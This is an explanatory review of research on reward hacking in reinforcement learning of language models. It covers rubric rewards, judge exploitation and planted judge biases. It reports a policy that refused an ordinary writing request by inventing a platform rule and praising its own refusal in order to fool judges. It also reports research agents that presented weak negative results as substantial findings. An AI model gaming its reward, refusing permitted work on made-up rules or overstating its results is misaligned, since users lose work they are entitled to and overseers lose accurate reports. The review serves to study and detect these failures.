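Some research questions have a short answer that is already known. A question might ask which university a novelist attended, identifying her only by a prize her first book won and the football club her brother played for. An agent could find a winner of the prize and guess that she is the right novelist without checking her brother's club. If the guess is right, a reward based only on the answer reinforces skipping the check.

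Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, add a rubric that rewards checking each clue. Before training, a language model splits the question into single statements about people or things the agent has to identify. A statement counts only if it meets three conditions:

- The final response names everyone and everything the statement refers to.
- The cited pages support the statement.
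- Other supported statements connect it to the final answer.

A judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides whether the first two conditions hold. A program checks the third by treating names and statements as points in a network and tracing the links outwards from the answer. This check prevents the agent from earning credit for another footballer who played for the club but has no connection to the novelist. The system also reads at most 20 of the cited pages, so citing hundreds doesn't help.

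Let O be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let R be the attempt's share of satisfied statements divided by the highest share in its group. The reward is

(1 − α) × O + α × O × R

with α = 0.3. If two correct attempts satisfy 80% and 40% of the statements, and nobody in the group does better, they earn 1 and 0.85. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well it cites its sources. Correctness therefore works as a gate, like the mandatory requirements in the banking tasks.

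Zhang and colleagues tested each part of the reward on a 4-billion-parameter model. The figures are plain averages of its accuracy on four sets of search questions:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3 |
| Correct answer only (α = 0) | 28.7 |
| Full method, α = 0.1 | 30.8 |
| Full method, α = 0.3 | 36.6 |
| Full method, α = 0.5 | 32.4 |
| α = 0.3, without requiring names | 34.3 |
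| α = 0.3, without checking connections | 31.9 |
| α = 0.3, with evidence credit for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

The models in this table could read twice as much text as in training. At the training limit, rewarding only the answer did improve accuracy, but the policy had learned to take shortcuts and didn't benefit from the higher limit.

Giving wrong answers credit for evidence produced the worst result. In groups with few correct answers, GRPO reinforced wrong attempts that had collected some evidence. Tao and colleagues found that ranking failed attempts helped in mathematics, perhaps because some attempts marked as failures were correct solutions. Such mislabeling is less likely when the answer is a single name.

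People checked the judge on ten trajectories and found it right on 97.7% of the names and 95.1% of the statements. Those trajectories came from the model before reinforcement learning, so the figures don't show how accurate the judge was on a policy that had trained against it. The method also needs a question with a known answer and explicit clues, and most research has neither.

### When the engineering works and the research doesn't

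In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the answers were not public. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

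The agents set up experiments, ran them and wrote papers without human help, so they might well have earned good marks on checks that the code runs and the figures can be recomputed. But both papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents proposed directions much like the authors', then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unused.

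AI reviewers had already found many of the same faults. The agents sent their drafts for automated review dozens of times, and none of the reviews they obtained recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, when they needed to redesign the research. A judge can therefore identify a poor paper without its feedback leading to a better one. A rubric that gives credit for acknowledging limitations might even reward the caveats.

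Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But some faults had little to do with taste, since both papers broke the conference's formatting rules. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, reproduced nearly all the failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models.

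### When the rubric is the whole reward

Medical advice and explanations of science often leave a program with nothing to check. A widely used reward for such tasks is the weighted share of criteria met, from Gunjal and colleagues:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is the judge's mark, 1 or 0. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. It phrases pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that avoiding them adds to the score.

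In one experiment on medical conversations, model-written rubrics worked better when they were based on a reference answer. A model trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a rubric written without a reference answer raised the score to 32.0%, and a rubric written with one raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%. Using the same general criteria for every question worked less well.

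GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the main results, so a policy that had learned to exploit it would have appeared to improve. Such exploitation is less likely to explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, but that gain was much smaller (up to 7% relative, compared with 31% on the medical test).

### Measuring exploitation with three other judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, Scale AI, examined this problem directly. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using one judge to supply the reward. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

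Every 25 steps, the researchers looked for newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge now marked as met but hadn't at the previous checkpoint. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel judges rejected it:

exploitation rate = weight of wrong new credits / weight of all new credits

If the policy gains credit on ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel judges reject the same four, the rate is 40%. A criterion that two judges reject and one accepts doesn't count as wrong, so the measure tends to be conservative.

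They compared a weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Agreement in the table is with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained model:

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
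| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off, and by the end most of the new credit that judge gave was undeserved. With the stronger judge, the training reward and the panel's scores rose together.

The steady 15–28% rate under the stronger judge is harder to interpret. Criteria whose verdict has just changed are likely to be borderline cases, on which any judge makes more mistakes than usual, so some new credits would be wrong even if the policy had not learned to exploit the judge. The rising rate under GPT-4o-mini is better evidence that training made the errors more common.

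Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to tell a patient to stop taking a drug and see a doctor within a day:

- In 36.0% of the cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement, such as an answer that mentions the doctor but not stopping the drug.
- In 34.6%, it assumed something the answer never stated, such as an instruction to stop that it inferred from a warning about side effects.
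- In 29.4%, it accepted something less specific or merely related, such as a general discussion of drug safety.

Splitting compound criteria into separate items should reduce the first kind of mistake, but the judge then has to get more verdicts right.

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the policy write some answers with the rubric in view, then compared the log-probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write that way without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training judge's scores kept rising until near the end, so they did not indicate that training should stop earlier.

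### High marks for worse answers

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. In the medical run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall quality fell by about a point. The rubrics' weighting helps explain this, since about 90% of it was on things an answer should contain and less than 9% was on things it should avoid or get right. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell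 slightly.

Listing ten facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways the answer could be wrong or padded. A policy can respond by mentioning everything that might be on the list. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and nobody has yet tested it by training on the same rubrics with different weights. Only model judges, and no people, compared the answers. Their preference for the shorter originals is notable because model judges often favour long answers.

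The same problem affects HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. These rubrics also put about three quarters of their weight on things an answer should include. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training, even though the panel considered its answers worse overall. A gain on HealthBench therefore isn't enough to show that rubric training improved the advice. Gunjal and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both rely on the benchmark for part of their evidence.

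### Answers that deceive other judges

A panel of judge models reveals exploitation only if the same outputs don't fool all of them. But Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a policy that had learned to produce outputs that fooled even judges not used in its training.

In one study, researchers treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, which run from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained on the larger model's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Each judge then supplied the reward for training other models on general requests.

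Policies trained with the immediate judges soon showed ordinary reward hacking: the training judge's scores rose while gpt-oss-120b's fell. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B was still reward hacking. Asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed, it refused, saying that the platform's rules forbade writing text. It then added a line announcing the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct and invented a detailed rule against exactly this request. It used the same approach in all of the more than 100 answers the researchers checked.

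The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which graded the policy on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another version, trained by comparing pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests, where OpenAI's o3 scored 86.8%. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn about the pattern, but the model still didn't detect it.

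A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers did not predict how policies trained with that judge would behave. An immediate judge with 14 billion parameters and a rubric scored 89.7 for agreement, but policies trained with it resorted to hacks that gpt-oss-120b could recognise. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored only 85.9, and the policy trained with it learned to deceive both the judge and gpt-oss-120b.

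The two deceived judges both came from OpenAI, and the training judges had learned from one of them, so models from other developers might have been harder to fool. Policies based on two Qwen models didn't reach such high scores on Arena-Hard. But the result still limits what a panel like the one in Mahmoud and colleagues' work can show, because an answer that deceived even one of its three judges would never count as exploitation.

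### Planting a bias to watch it spread

A real judge has many preferences at once, so it is hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one known preference at a time. In their environment, CHERRL, the reward is

ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer worth 0.4 that has the feature therefore beats one worth 0.8 that doesn't. The features were particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself.

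The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions. The policy learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight runs. The table shows the three instruction-following runs in which this happened. The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps and is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones:

| Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Strict instruction-following test | Arena-Hard |
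|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Particular layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The policy found the judge's preference for a feature sooner when that feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training for quality then made the feature more common too. The three health runs with hacking followed the same order. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a developer could look for problems in advance by listing features a judge may like and measuring which ones occur most often in the starting policy's best answers.

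The self-praising model followed instructions worst, and much worse than before training (31.7). On Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares pairs of answers, it scored higher than the model trained without any planted preference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences the hacked models had learned.

### What length, format and copying checks leave open

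Writing tasks often include some requirements that a program can check. When training its Kimi K2 model, released in July 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used programs to check whether answers followed instructions about matters such as length, and a language model to judge whether they followed instructions that needed interpretation. It also checked answers for false claims of having followed an instruction.

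A minimum length does little against an answer like the false refusal, because a word counter would include the invented rule and the self-praise, which could make up much of the 350 words the user asked for. A maximum length might be more useful, since it would limit the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues observed, but a short answer can still be wrong or dull.

A program can also catch only some copying. It can find long runs of words that a report shares with its sources, but it would flag legitimate quotations unless they were marked, and it would miss a report that paraphrased one source sentence by sentence and added nothing. Format checks are the easiest to satisfy. Once every attempt has the required headings, the check no longer affects training, and only the judge's scores determine which report is rated better.

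### Training the judge where answers are known

Moonshot also tried to improve the judge itself during training. For open-ended requests, Kimi K2 acts as its own critic, comparing pairs of its answers against a set of rubrics. Some of the rules forbid opening with praise or explaining why the answer is good, which would rule out the self-praise in the CHERRL experiment. Moonshot also keeps updating the critic on attempts at tasks with checkable answers. It hopes that a critic that learns to recognise sound solutions in mathematics or programming will also judge essays and advice better.

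Moonshot did not publish a comparison with a critic that skipped these updates, so the evidence has to come from other work, some of which is encouraging. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning first, and their developers trained the reasoning largely on mathematics and code. When Liu and colleagues used an unmodified Qwen3-8B to compare pairs of answers to general requests, it agreed with gpt-oss-120b 79.8% of the time without reasoning and 85.0% with it. That suggests some transfer from checkable tasks to judgment, although gpt-oss-120b is also a reasoning model and may agree more often with judges that reason.

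A model can also be a useful judge of its own work. When Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model their policy started from, training still raised the average score by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. But they did not keep updating this judge on checkable tasks, as Moonshot does with its critic, and the judge had help from rubrics based on searches. The result therefore supports self-criticism more than transfer from checkable tasks.

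Policies can transfer skills between short-answer questions and long-form writing. Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model only on questions with short, known answers, yet it improved at writing open-ended research reports. It scored 42.0, compared with 39.3 for training on correct answers alone and 37.5 before reinforcement learning. DR Tulu's reinforcement learning used only long answers, yet raised its accuracy on short factual questions from 58.0% to 61.3%. In both cases, the skill that transferred was probably searching for evidence and using it. Judging which of two essays is better may depend on quite different skills.

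The evidence against relying on transfer comes from training policies against the judge. Liu and colleagues' policies improved very little when trained against the unmodified Qwen3 judge, even though its agreement was better when it reasoned. Even the judges they trained on correct labels for the same kind of request ended up rewarding hacks. The problem also appeared within mathematics, where the policy's accuracy collapsed when Tao and colleagues relied on a reward model alone for hard-to-check problems.

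Continuing to train the critic on checkable tasks might help, because the training data would include the policy's latest behavior. If the policy refused a mathematics problem by citing an invented rule, it would fail the check, and the critic could learn to give such refusals low scores on every task. But padding an essay with plausible claims has no obvious equivalent in a problem with one right answer, so this training might never correct a critic that rewards padding. Researchers could test this by training two policies from the same starting point, one with a critic that keeps learning from checkable tasks and one with a frozen critic. Experts could then compare the two policies' essays without knowing which policy wrote which.
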